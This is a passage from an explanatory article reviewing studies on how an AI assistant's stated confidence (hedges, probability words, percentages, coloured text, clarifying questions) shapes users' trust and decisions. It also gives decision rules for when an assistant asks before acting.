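Fregosi and colleagues conclude that well-calibrated confidence improves decisions, but part of the 20-to-2 gap comes from how they define "calibrated". If an assistant's "high" confidence means 90%, one in ten of its "high" answers should be wrong, and the study's definition would count each of those expected errors as miscalibrated.

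The assistant in the first row of the earlier table shows how much difference this can make. As it states, it is right in 90% of the cases it labels "high" and 50% of those it labels "low". Assume that a user follows only the "high" recommendations, decides the other cases alone, and would be right 60% of the time alone on any kind of case. By the study's definition, 70 of 100 cases are calibrated, with 45 right recommendations labeled high and 25 wrong ones labeled low. The user gets all 45 of the first group and 15 of the second right, for a total of 60. Alone, the user would get 42 right, so the gain is about 26 percentage points. The other 30 cases are miscalibrated, with 5 wrong recommendations labeled high and 25 right ones labeled low. The user gets 15 of these right, compared with 18 alone, a loss of 10 points. The two groups differ by about 36 points even though the assistant is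 calibrated throughout, because the definition sorts cases by whether the label happened to match the outcome.

The experiment does show that people act on the confidence label, even though it matched the outcome in only eight of the 15 cases labelled high or low, little better than chance. The scores for the two kinds of mistake are almost the same whether the cases are sorted by calibration or by label, because wrong advice in a "miscalibrated" case is wrong advice with a high label. People also rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 against 1.87 out of 4), and this difference was bigger than the one between calibrated and miscalibrated cases (2.21 against 2.09).

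The experiment can't show whether a label is better than no label, since all the advice had one. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the differences may come from the puzzles.

### When an answer replaces "I don't know"

Sometimes neither the user nor the assistant knows the answer, and the best decision is to leave the question open. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro studied this in five experiments with 3,132 people (*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, 2026). Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some also had access to AI advice.

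The table gives the share of questions that people left unanswered when they earned nothing extra for being right.

| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded AI answers on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: as 1b, plus a confidence rating for each answer | 17% | 1% |
| 3: as 1b, repeated with new participants | 32% | 2% |
| 4: recorded AI answers shown automatically | 35% | 1% |

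Press coverage combined figures from different experiments. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* that "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The "I don't know" figures come from experiment 1b. The accuracy figures pool several groups that were not paid for accuracy. The confidence figures come from experiment 2, where "I don't know" answers fell from 17% to 1%.

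The researchers made the advice wrong on purpose by asking about details that online text rarely mentions and using a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got them wrong almost every time. The fall in accuracy therefore shows how far people follow wrong advice, but it is weak evidence of the usual effect of having an assistant. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest question but were frequently right on the others, so access to one of them might have raised accuracy. Still, the people with AI gave more answers and fewer right ones, so some of them missed questions they would have got right without it.

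The fall in "I don't know" answers may have been sensible delegation, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't have been because the advice was wrong. Participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail. Someone who expects an assistant to be right about films most of the time has a good reason to repeat its answer.

In experiment 2, participants who had AI and were paid for accuracy mostly chose sensibly given what they believed about the advice, but they believed far too much of it. The paid groups gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering was worthwhile only if they had more than a 50% chance of being right. Those with AI reported 73.5% confidence on average, which made answering look worthwhile. But they were right on only 17% of questions and declined 2%, so they lost about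 6 cents a question. Paid participants without AI were right on 33%, declined 21% and lost about 1 cent a question.

In experiment 3, paid participants also saw a reminder of the payment rule beside every question. Among people with AI, those with the payment and the reminder left 8% of questions unanswered, compared with 2% for those with neither, and got 16% right instead of 11%. They also asked for advice on fewer questions, 4.5 of the six instead of 5.3.

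None of the five experiments compared advice that included a statement of doubt with advice that didn't, so they don't show whether a "low confidence" label would get people to say "I don't know" again. It might, since *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that showing a language model's uncertainty made people less confident in their own final answers, though only in some display formats.

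### When the assistant disagrees

Advice can also affect people who reject it. Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School tested this in a 440-person experiment published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. According to Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, each participant had a short conversation with another player, decided how much money to give, and predicted how much the other had given. The participant then saw an estimate labelled as coming from an AI and made a final prediction. The researchers had set this estimate above or below the participant's own, and no AI had analysed the conversation.

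People were less confident after seeing the estimate, and the drop was larger among those who rejected it. People should be somewhat less sure when a usually reliable adviser disagrees with them, even if they keep their answer. But this estimate contained no information about the other player, so any doubt it caused was unwarranted. The Denver traveller could lose confidence in the same way if her assistant labelled the "Noted" email hostile and she disagreed, even if the assistant had no better evidence than she did.

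The experiment also measured how well people's confidence matched the accuracy of their predictions. Among people whose confidence matched their accuracy well, 48% of the less confident moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of the more confident. Where the match was poor, confidence made less difference to whether people moved. This fits the finding in *Are You Really Sure?* that using advice well depends on knowing how good one's own judgement is. However, Salvador notes that there was no group without advice for comparison. Being asked the same question twice might lower people's confidence by itself.

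### Learning to correct a bad signal

Someone who uses an assistant every day might learn that when it states 90% confidence, it is right only 70% of the time. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can do this. In each of 50 rounds, 200 participants saw a cloud of coloured dots, an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots, and the AI's confidence. They said whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. Since the colours were equally common, the confidence figure was the only useful clue.

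| The AI's confidence | Participants' accuracy, first 10 rounds | Participants' accuracy, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with an equation:

log[*v*/(1 − *v*)] = *b* + *w* × log[*c*/(1 − *c*)]

Here *c* is the confidence the AI states, and *v* is the participant's estimate of the chance that the AI is right. The number *b* is the participant's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how strongly the participant responds to changes in its stated confidence. When *b* = 0 and *w* = 1, *v* equals *c*. After each round, *b* and *w* shift in proportion to how surprising the result was.

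At the start, participants treated a stated confidence of 50% as about a 65% chance that the AI was right. By the end, people with the overconfident AI treated it as about 13%, and people with the underconfident AI treated it as about 92%. Participants had more trouble when higher stated confidence meant the AI was less likely to be right. In that group, 44% still got no more than 60% of the last 20 rounds right, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups.

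So people can learn to correct for a signal that is consistently too high or too low. But the task made learning unusually easy. Someone who used the confidence figures perfectly could have identified the AI's mistakes with 97% accuracy. The signal's discrimination, as described in the previous section, was about 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested scored between 0.51 and 0.64, so even a practiced user could learn little from those agents' confidence about whether they were right.

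Participants also learned the right answer after every round, which an assistant's user often doesn't. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) show how much this feedback matters in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Their experiments tested the effect of an assistant's track record, with no confidence figure attached to each answer. In the third experiment, students discussed four reasoning questions with a language model that always argued for the right answer or always for the wrong one. The model then argued for the wrong answer on a fifth question, which each student had already answered correctly with about 95% confidence.

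| | Gave in to the wrong answer, after four rounds of right advice | Gave in to the wrong answer, after four rounds of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Told the right answer after each round | 67% | 21% |
| Not told | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no reliable difference (the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance). In an earlier experiment, students had little confidence on the final question. Without feedback, the assistant persuaded 90% of them after four rounds of right advice and 89% after four rounds of wrong advice, even though those who had received only wrong advice rated the assistant as wrong more often.

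Feedback protected people from the bad assistant but made them more vulnerable to a mistake by the good one. After seeing the good assistant proved right four times, two thirds of students abandoned a correct answer because of its wrong advice. A good record is a reason to trust an assistant in general, but people can't use it to spot the occasional wrong answer. For that, they would need a signal that varies from answer to answer and is good at separating right answers from wrong ones.

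Jones and colleagues point out that interpersonal questions may never get a decisive answer, so the traveller could take the assistant's advice on emails like "Noted" for years without learning how much to discount it.

People don't always revise their opinion of an assistant, even after feedback. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed 7,200 rounds in which 240 people used AI help with grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each round, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of rounds, their estimate didn't change.

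Leaving an estimate unchanged is less stubborn than it looks. Suppose someone believes the AI is 80% accurate and gives that belief as much weight as ten past answers. One more right answer should raise her estimate only to 9/11, or about 82%, and she may not bother to move a slider two points. A wrong answer should lower it to 8/11, or about 73%. Participants were indeed more likely to change their estimate when the outcome was further from what they had expected. Biswas and colleagues caution that participants who left their figure unchanged could have rounded it, not reported a small change, or failed to learn.

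Developers could warn users when an AI's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that such warnings made people better at noticing the mismatch but also lowered their trust in the AI, even when it was underconfident and deserved more trust than its stated confidence suggested.

### How the assistant's confidence changes the user's

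A confidence signal can also affect how sure people are of their own judgement. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted from personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone, rating their confidence each time. The AI was right in 80% of cases and stated 80.4% confidence on average, so it was almost perfectly calibrated overall.

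Participants' confidence in their own predictions moved closer to the AI's while they worked with it, and stayed closer after the AI was gone. Their accuracy didn't change. Working alone, they were right about 64% of the time, so an average confidence near 80% fit the AI's accuracy but was too high for theirs. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its level made their calibration worse. In the first stage, more accurate participants tended to be slightly more confident, but that link disappeared in the second and third stages.

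This could undermine the policy of following only the "high" recommendations, which works when a user can recognise the cases where she is more likely than the assistant to be right. If her confidence shifts toward the assistant's, she becomes worse at recognising those cases, even if every figure it shows is accurate. The effect was modest, and because everyone worked with the AI in the middle stage, practice may explain some of the change. Feedback again seemed to help, because among participants who learned after each prediction whether they had been right, confidence in the last stage was no longer measurably closer to the AI's than it had been at the start.

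## Should confidence be given in words, numbers or highlighted text?

Suppose the Denver traveller's assistant has found a nonstop flight and estimates a 70% chance that the fare it saw is still on sale. It could start its answer with "I'm not sure, but", call the fare "likely" to be available, add a "medium confidence" label, print "70%", or colour the price red. On a smart speaker, it would have to express the doubt aloud. The estimate is the same each time, but people respond to these forms differently, and some forms meant to make people careful lead them to follow the assistant more.

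### Hedging phrases

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from an AI search engine. The answers came from Microsoft Copilot in July 2023 and were lightly edited, and four of the eight were wrong. One group saw the answers without hedges. For the other two groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

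| | Same answer as the AI | Right answers | Willingness to use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with "It's not clear, but…" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

The first-person hedge ("I'm not sure") significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy, mainly because people followed fewer wrong answers. The impersonal hedge ("It's not clear") changed both measures in the same direction, but the changes could be due to chance. The two hedged groups didn't differ significantly from each other on either measure, so this is only weak evidence that the first-person wording works better.

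A good hedge should make people doubt the particular answer it is attached to, and the impersonal hedge may have done this better. Among people shown the impersonal hedge, agreement fell from 84.7% on unhedged answers to 70.9% on hedged ones. With the first-person hedge, it fell from 79.5% to 73.4%, which could be chance. The first-person hedge seems to have worked partly by making people warier of the AI in general. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, people who had seen "I'm not sure" on other questions got 43.6% right, compared with about 33% in each of the other two groups that had AI.

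General wariness paid off in this experiment because the AI was wrong half the time. The hedges themselves carried no information, since the researchers placed them at random. In an exploratory breakdown, the impersonal hedge raised people's accuracy by 15.2 percentage points on questions the AI got wrong and lowered it by 11.7 points on questions the AI got right. If an AI is right in a share *a* of cases, the net effect of such a hedge is

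15.2(1 − *a*) − 11.7*a*

which is positive only if *a* is below about 57%. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same random hedge would cost its users about 9 points. For the first-person hedge, the gain was 8.4 points and the loss 3.0, so the break-even point is about 74%. People would probably respond differently to a better AI, so these figures are rough. But they do suggest that a mostly reliable assistant shouldn't hedge everything to be safe. Its hedges need to fall mainly on the answers that are wrong.

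The wording also affected what people thought caused the uncertainty. Of those who saw the first-person hedge, 20.7% attributed it to the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who saw the impersonal one. The impersonal group more often thought the AI had found conflicting information or the question was hard. A few participants suspected the hedge was meant to avoid liability or make the AI seem more human. With "It's unclear whether this fare includes a bag", the Denver traveller at least knows to check the airline's rules, whereas "I'm not sure" could mean that the rules are unclear or that the assistant can't read them.

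In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people answers from older models that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident, whichever model had written the answer.

They also gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest version had about nine words and contained only the hedge and the answer. The extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, both close to the 0.5 expected by chance. A long explanation after a hedge such as "I'm somewhat sure" may therefore weaken the hedge's effect.

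In this part of the study, too, the wording was unrelated to how likely the answer was to be right. To estimate the effect of honest wording, Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, though, probably because few of them knew the subjects. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they went along with the AI 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, and the AI would have been right 39%.

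### How likely is "likely"?

Words such as "likely" indicate a rough probability, while "I'm not sure" doesn't indicate one. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, pooled psychology studies in which people put numbers on such words, and built a table of 115 phrases with an average of 336 ratings each. On average, people took "very likely" to mean 85%, "possible" 46% and "not likely" 21%. The average for "likely" was between about 66% and 72%, depending on the study.

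Individual readers varied widely around these averages. In one of the studies, the middle half of interpretations of "likely" ranged from 55% to 85%. About a quarter of readers therefore took it to mean little more than an even chance, while another quarter took it to mean a chance at least as high as the average interpretation of "very likely".

That is compatible with an older review, by Mosteller and Youtz, of 20 studies covering 52 expressions. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), the review found that different populations broadly agreed on most of the words. Two groups can have the same average even if the people within each group disagree. The exception was "possible", on which the groups differed, perhaps because it can mean either that something can't be ruled out, which is true of a 2% chance, or that it might well happen.

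People can interpret the same phrase differently enough to change a decision. Suppose the traveller can pay $60 for cover that refunds her $300 fare if her meeting moves. The cover is worth buying, on average, if the chance of a move is above 60/300, or 20%. Her assistant tells her the meeting is "not likely" to move. She should decline the cover if she takes that to mean 10%, but buy it if she takes it to mean 30%. The average reading, 21%, is so close to the threshold that the phrase doesn't help her decide.

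Language models add another mismatch by using these words differently from people. Duan and colleagues found that models often use "possible" for answers that are much less uncertain than people would take the word to mean. When the researchers used the human table to convert models' phrases into numbers, the numbers separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight tests. They did worse than chance in the eighth, which tested GPT-4o on school mathematics problems.

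Their remedy is a separate table for each model, based on how often its answers with each phrase are right. A developer could use it to change the model's wording. If a model's "possible" answers are right 85% of the time, the software could replace "possible" with "very likely". The wording would then match the model's accuracy better, but users would still differ in how they interpret "very likely".

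### Labels and percentages

A percentage gives the level of confidence without specifying what the confidence is about. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Should I Trust This?*, using interviews, a survey and a large experiment. During the study, four of the six authors worked at Meta, which makes its own AI assistant.

In one study, eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 saw mock-ups of a chatbot discussing a medicine's side effects. The mock-ups showed confidence in several forms, including percentages such as "85%" and "30%". Some users took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the same interview.

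These readings call for different actions. The user should check a medical answer if "85%" means a 15% chance that it is wrong, but needn't if it means that the AI has already checked. A sample of eight young people is too small to show how common each reading is. Their confusion is understandable, though, because a single figure can combine doubts about several different things, as in the "51% confident" flight example.

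Most of the eight preferred percentages to "high" and "low" because numbers seemed more exact, although some found a percentage vague if nobody explained where it came from. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users, 79% said it would be important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health advice, compared with 59% for everyday questions such as trip planning and 58% for relationship and family advice. But asking the chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources.

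Each of the experiment's 5,151 participants saw one screenshot, in which a chatbot answered a question about caring for a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong. It came with a label, a percentage, a more prominent label in a speech bubble, source icons, source icons plus confident or doubtful wording, or nothing.

People rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence ones 3.62, so the signals had only a very small effect. Even with a low-confidence signal, shown as "30%" in the percentage version, the average rating stayed on the "accurate" side of the scale. Plain labels produced slightly more initial trust than percentages, which is not necessarily an advantage when the answer may be wrong. The indicators often did no better on perceived accuracy and trust than showing nothing.

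Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the differences between the types of indicator disappeared. Confidence signals are meant to help people before they know the outcome, so this matters less than it might seem. Whether the answer was right had a far larger effect. Among people who had seen a confidence signal, trust rose by 0.45 points when the answer proved right and fell by 1.42 points when it proved wrong. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust also fell slightly further after high confidence than after low confidence (0.57 points against 0.41). Warren and colleagues conclude that developers should prefer cautious signals, since people judge a confident mistake especially harshly. But they measured only impressions and nobody had to act on the answer, so the experiment can't show which form leads to better decisions.

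### Coloured words and confidence for each step

An answer about a flight contains many claims, and the assistant may be sure of some and unsure of others. More detailed displays try to show which is which. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* compared two of them with a single score for the whole answer. In the study, 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on four of them. They could also follow links in the answers or search the web. The content of the answers was the same for all four groups of 48, but the display differed:

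- The first group saw no confidence signal.
- The second saw a bar with one percentage for the whole answer.
- The third saw a diagram that linked the main claim to the arguments for and against it, with a percentage on each.
- The fourth saw words shaded red, darker where the model was less certain. They could hover over a word for its exact figure and hide the paler shading.

| Display | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Right answers overall | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
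|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Red words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

No display changed accuracy by more than chance could explain. The single score and the step-by-step scores made people less confident in their own answers but did not significantly change how often they followed the AI.

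Marking doubtful words in red raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, and the increase was about the same whether the AI was right or wrong. The paper suggests that marking the doubtful words reassures people about the rest. The shading was based on word probabilities, so a false claim in predictable words would stay unmarked, while a harmless word with several good synonyms could turn red. Some participants found the shading useful for deciding what to check, and others called it "visual noise".

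Highlighting may work better if it marks something the user can act on. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting the code that programmers were likely to edit helped them finish faster. In another experiment they cite, highlighting uncertain text reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers. In the Denver answer, colouring the price would help because fares change often, but colouring "nonstop" because the model might equally have written "direct" would only distract.

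The step-by-step diagram reduced checking. People who saw it opened links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for those who saw no signal, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. This could be a problem because the same model wrote the answer and produced the percentages on the diagram. If the model is wrong about a step, it may also be wrong about how doubtful that step is.

People who saw the diagram may mostly have skipped searches they didn't need, since they searched on 15.7% of the questions the AI got right and 33.9% of those it got wrong. They followed wrong answers no more often than people without a signal. But they didn't get more questions right, perhaps because the questions were so hard. One participant who described checking carefully and feeling very confident got only half of them right.

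The study compared a bar, a diagram and coloured text, which differed in format as well as level of detail. One display used word probabilities, and the other two used percentages the model generated as part of its answer. The lower rate of checking might therefore have come from the diagram format, whatever numbers it showed. The researchers left the estimates uncalibrated because they wanted to show people what current models produce.

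As in Kim and colleagues' experiment, the AI was wrong half the time, and this affects which display looks best. The red words raised agreement by 5.9 points on right answers and 5.6 points on wrong ones, so their effects on accuracy nearly cancel out when there are equal numbers of each. With an assistant that is right 90% of the time, the same increases would raise accuracy by about 5 points. The gain would come from people following a good assistant more often, even if the colours hadn't identified any mistakes.

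### Speed and tone of voice

None of these experiments used speech, where people also judge confidence from how someone talks. Colombatto and Fleming (2026) studied one such cue, speed, in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*. In the first of seven experiments, 113 people watched another person and a robot decide which of two grainy images contained a faint striped pattern, and rated how confident each seemed from 0 to 100. The same rules generated both sets of choices, so the person and the robot were equally accurate and equally fast.

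People rated the robot's choices as more confident than the person's, at 54 against 46. Faster choices also seemed more confident, and speed had a somewhat stronger effect for the robot. The gap between machine and person appeared again on general-knowledge questions, but it wasn't statistically clear when the task was to identify emotions, which is closer to interpreting the colleague's "Noted". In the last experiment, people watched one algorithm do better than another, then rated both while the two performed equally well. People still rated the one with the better record as more confident.

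An assistant that gives no confidence signal can still seem confident, and a quick reply may add to that impression. But reply speed can depend on the internet connection or how busy the company's servers are, which have nothing to do with whether the answer is right. Tone could also mislead. Colombatto and Fleming note that people infer confidence from the way others speak, so a synthetic voice that delivers guesses and facts in the same brisk tone may make the guesses sound better founded than they are. Their experiments didn't test voices, though, so it would take a direct test to show how much tone matters.

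### On a phone or a smart speaker

People in these experiments had more time than most users of an assistant. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study spent about two minutes on each question, and Warren and colleagues required theirs to look at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds. Someone approving a flight while walking to a meeting may look at the screen for three seconds. One young person Warren and colleagues interviewed said she probably wouldn't check a source if she was in a rush. The effects of confidence signals were modest in these experiments and may well be smaller in everyday use.

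A short phrase can express confidence on both phones and smart speakers. A diagram of arguments is hard to fit on a phone, touch screens have no mouse pointer to hover over a red word, and speakers can't show colour. The nine-word answers in Steyvers and colleagues' study suggest that leaving out a long explanation loses little. The phrase should come at the start of the answer, where both hedging experiments put it, because a busy user may approve a purchase before reaching the end.

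The phrase should also name what is uncertain, as in "There's about a 7 in 10 chance that this fare is still available." "I'm 70% confident" leaves that out. None of these experiments compared the two wordings, so the advantage of the more specific one is plausible but untested.

Someone using a smart speaker can't look back at a percentage they only half heard. The assistant could instead mention the uncertainty in its question: "The fare may have gone up. Should I book it if it's still under $300?" The user can answer that correctly without working out what "70% confident" means.

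## When should an assistant ask before it acts?

An assistant that asks "Should I book the 6:40 for $400?" shows that it isn't sure enough to go ahead alone. Unlike a percentage or a coloured word, the question also lets the user decide. An assistant that never asks will sometimes buy the wrong ticket. But the user has to stop what she is doing to read and answer each question, so an assistant that asks about everything saves her little work.

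### When a question is worth the interruption

Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) gives a standard way to weigh these drawbacks. It describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email a person opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked her first if it was in the middle, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment if it was high.

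The two thresholds come from comparing average outcomes. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action, *V* its value to her if she does, *C* its harm to her if she doesn't, and *k* the inconvenience of a question. Assume that her answer shows whether she wants the action.

| | She wants it | She doesn't want it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | *V* | −*C* | *pV* − (1 − *p*)*C* |
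| Ask first | *V* − *k* | −*k* | *pV* − *k* |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Acting beats asking when (1 − *p*)*C* is less than *k*, which means when

*p* > 1 − *k*/*C*

Asking beats doing nothing when *p* > *k*/*V*. (This is a simple special case. Horvitz lets every outcome have its own value.)

Suppose a question costs the user $1 of attention. If wrongly moving a meeting would cost her $5 in apologies and rearranging, the assistant should move it without asking only if it is more than 80% sure she wants it moved. For buying a $400 non-refundable ticket, the threshold is 1 − 1/400, or 99.75%. If moving the meeting would be worth $20 to her, the assistant should ask even if there is only a 6% chance that she wants it moved. When the benefit of acting correctly and the cost of acting wrongly are both tiny, as in filing a newsletter, there may be no level of confidence at which asking is best.

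The rule works only if the probability is accurate. Suppose an assistant reports 99.9% confidence in the $400 ticket but is right 90% of the time. It calculates that buying without asking would lose 40 cents on average, which is less than the $1 cost of a question, so it buys. The true average loss is $40. This mistake is realistic because agents tend to be overconfident about their own work.

It is also hard to verify that an assistant meets a high threshold. To be 95% confident that it buys the wrong ticket less than once in 400 times, a tester would need to see about 1,200 purchases in a row without a mistake. Until testers have such evidence for a given kind of purchase, requiring approval for every purchase, as OpenAI does for its dots, is safer than relying on the assistant's confidence.

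Developers can instead lower *C*. If the airline allows free cancellation for a day and the user will certainly see the confirmation in time, a wrong booking might cost her only $5 of trouble, and the threshold drops from 99.75% to 80%. An assistant can also do only part of the job. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the user the relevant week instead of guessing. For the Denver trip, the assistant could hold a seat, if the airline offers that, or fill in the booking form and let the user submit it.

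How much a question bothers the user also depends on when it arrives. A traveller might pay $1 to avoid one while she is waiting for coffee and $10 while she is giving a presentation. Horvitz found that people wanted more time with long emails than short ones before LookOut offered to help, so the program waited longer when an email was long. If the user ignored a question, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. A flight assistant can't always wait, because the fare may rise.

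### Doubt about the request and doubt about success

The rule assumes that the user's answer settles the matter, but often she doesn't know the answer either. If her reply would prevent only a share *s* of the assistant's mistakes, asking saves *s*(1 − *p*)*C* on average, and the assistant should act unasked when

*p* > 1 − *k*/(*sC*)

The assistant should ask when it is unsure what the traveller wants, such as whether she would accept a connection, because *s* is then close to 1. If it is unsure whether the action will succeed, such as whether the fare is still available, *s* is close to 0 because she can't settle the question. The assistant should then check the airline's site or, if it can't, warn her.

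To act on this distinction, an agent needs separate estimates of the two doubts. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) gets them by changing the agent's instructions. Before each action, the agent rates how incomplete the request is. A rating of 0 means the request has only one correct reading, 0.5 means it leaves open at least one choice the user probably has a preference about, and 1 means critical details are missing. At 0.5 or above, the agent has to ask. Otherwise it acts, and separately states its confidence that the action will help complete the task.

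Matsnev tested this on five language models with simulated online shopping and household tasks, and made half the requests vague by deleting details, such as "black" and "leather" from a request for a black leather item. The table compares the two separate ratings with a single confidence score, using results averaged across the five models.

| Tasks | Ratings | Vague requests on which the agent asked | Of all requests on which it asked, share that were vague |
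|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | One score | 14% | 26% |
| Shopping | Two scores | 48% | 45% |
| Household | One score | 34% | 72% |
| Household | Two scores | 70% | 71% |

With two scores, the agents noticed many more of the vague requests. In the household tasks, they did this without asking more needless questions for each useful one. In the shopping tasks, however, only 45% of their questions were about vague requests. Asking at random would have put that share at about 50%, since half the requests were vague. GLM-4.7 asked for clarification on about 83% of the vague shopping requests, while GPT-5.1 did so on about 11%.

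The improvement may come from more forceful instructions rather than from separating the two doubts. The two-score instructions also required the agent to be "meticulous" about open choices and to ask a question when a score was above the threshold, whereas the single-score instructions only required it to seek clarification if the goal was ambiguous.

The extra ratings also seem to have distracted the agent somewhat from the task. Across all the tests, average success fell from 28.6% with one score to 27.0% with two. For GPT-5.1, success on simulations of real websites fell from 32% to 19%. Matsnev noticed that in some failed runs the agent wrote at length about whether the request was vague and gave little thought to what to do. Stated confidence in the actions was too high with either method.

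### What people do after answering a question

A good question from an assistant can make the user less careful with the answer that follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then saw one recommendation that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one requirement. For the smart lock, for example, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install it herself, then recommend a lock that fit her answer but would take two weeks to arrive when the deadline was one week.

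| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the recommendations that followed questions fitted people's stated preferences, while those given without questions fitted them only by chance. Both groups distinguished good recommendations from bad ones about equally well, with a gap in acceptance of 22 points without questions and 24 points with them. The people who were asked questions accepted more of both kinds. That would help users of an assistant that is nearly always right, but hurt them when two in three recommendations are flawed, as in this experiment.

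More worryingly, people were especially likely to miss mistakes close to what they had been asked about. They accepted 60% of recommendations with a flaw in a part that a question had covered, compared with 43% when the flaw was elsewhere. They also named the flaw less often in their requests for changes (23% against 37%). If the Denver traveller has just told her assistant that she wants a nonstop flight, she may see "nonstop" in the reply and overlook that the flight lands after her meeting starts. An assistant could reduce this risk by repeating her fixed requirements next to its recommendation, although the experiment didn't test that.

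### When to check during a long task

An assistant that plans a whole trip may take dozens of actions, and asking permission for each would take longer than planning the trip by hand. But if it asks only at the end, a wrong date chosen at the start may have made every later step wrong. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing when to ask during the task.

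They began by watching eight people use three existing agents, and seven of them disliked being asked to confirm only at the end. When a result looked wrong, people usually went back to the beginning, looked for the first bad step, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. The model adds up the time this takes. Let *i* be the last step the user has confirmed and *j* the step at which the agent next asks her to check. The expected time to finish is

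*c* + *P*₀*F*(*j*) + Σ *P*ₘ[(*m* − *i*)*d* + *f* + (*j* − *m* + 1)*r* + *F*(*m* − 1)]

Here *c* is the time it takes to confirm. *P*₀ is the chance that every step after *i* is right, and *P*ₘ is the chance that the first mistake is at step *m*. The formula sums over every *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. The user needs *d* seconds to inspect each step and *f* to explain the fix, and the agent needs *r* to redo each step. The model also allows these times to vary by step. *F*(*x*) is the shortest expected time to finish once everything up to step *x* is known to be right. A program works backwards from the final step, which always has a check, to find the checkpoints that give the shortest expected time.

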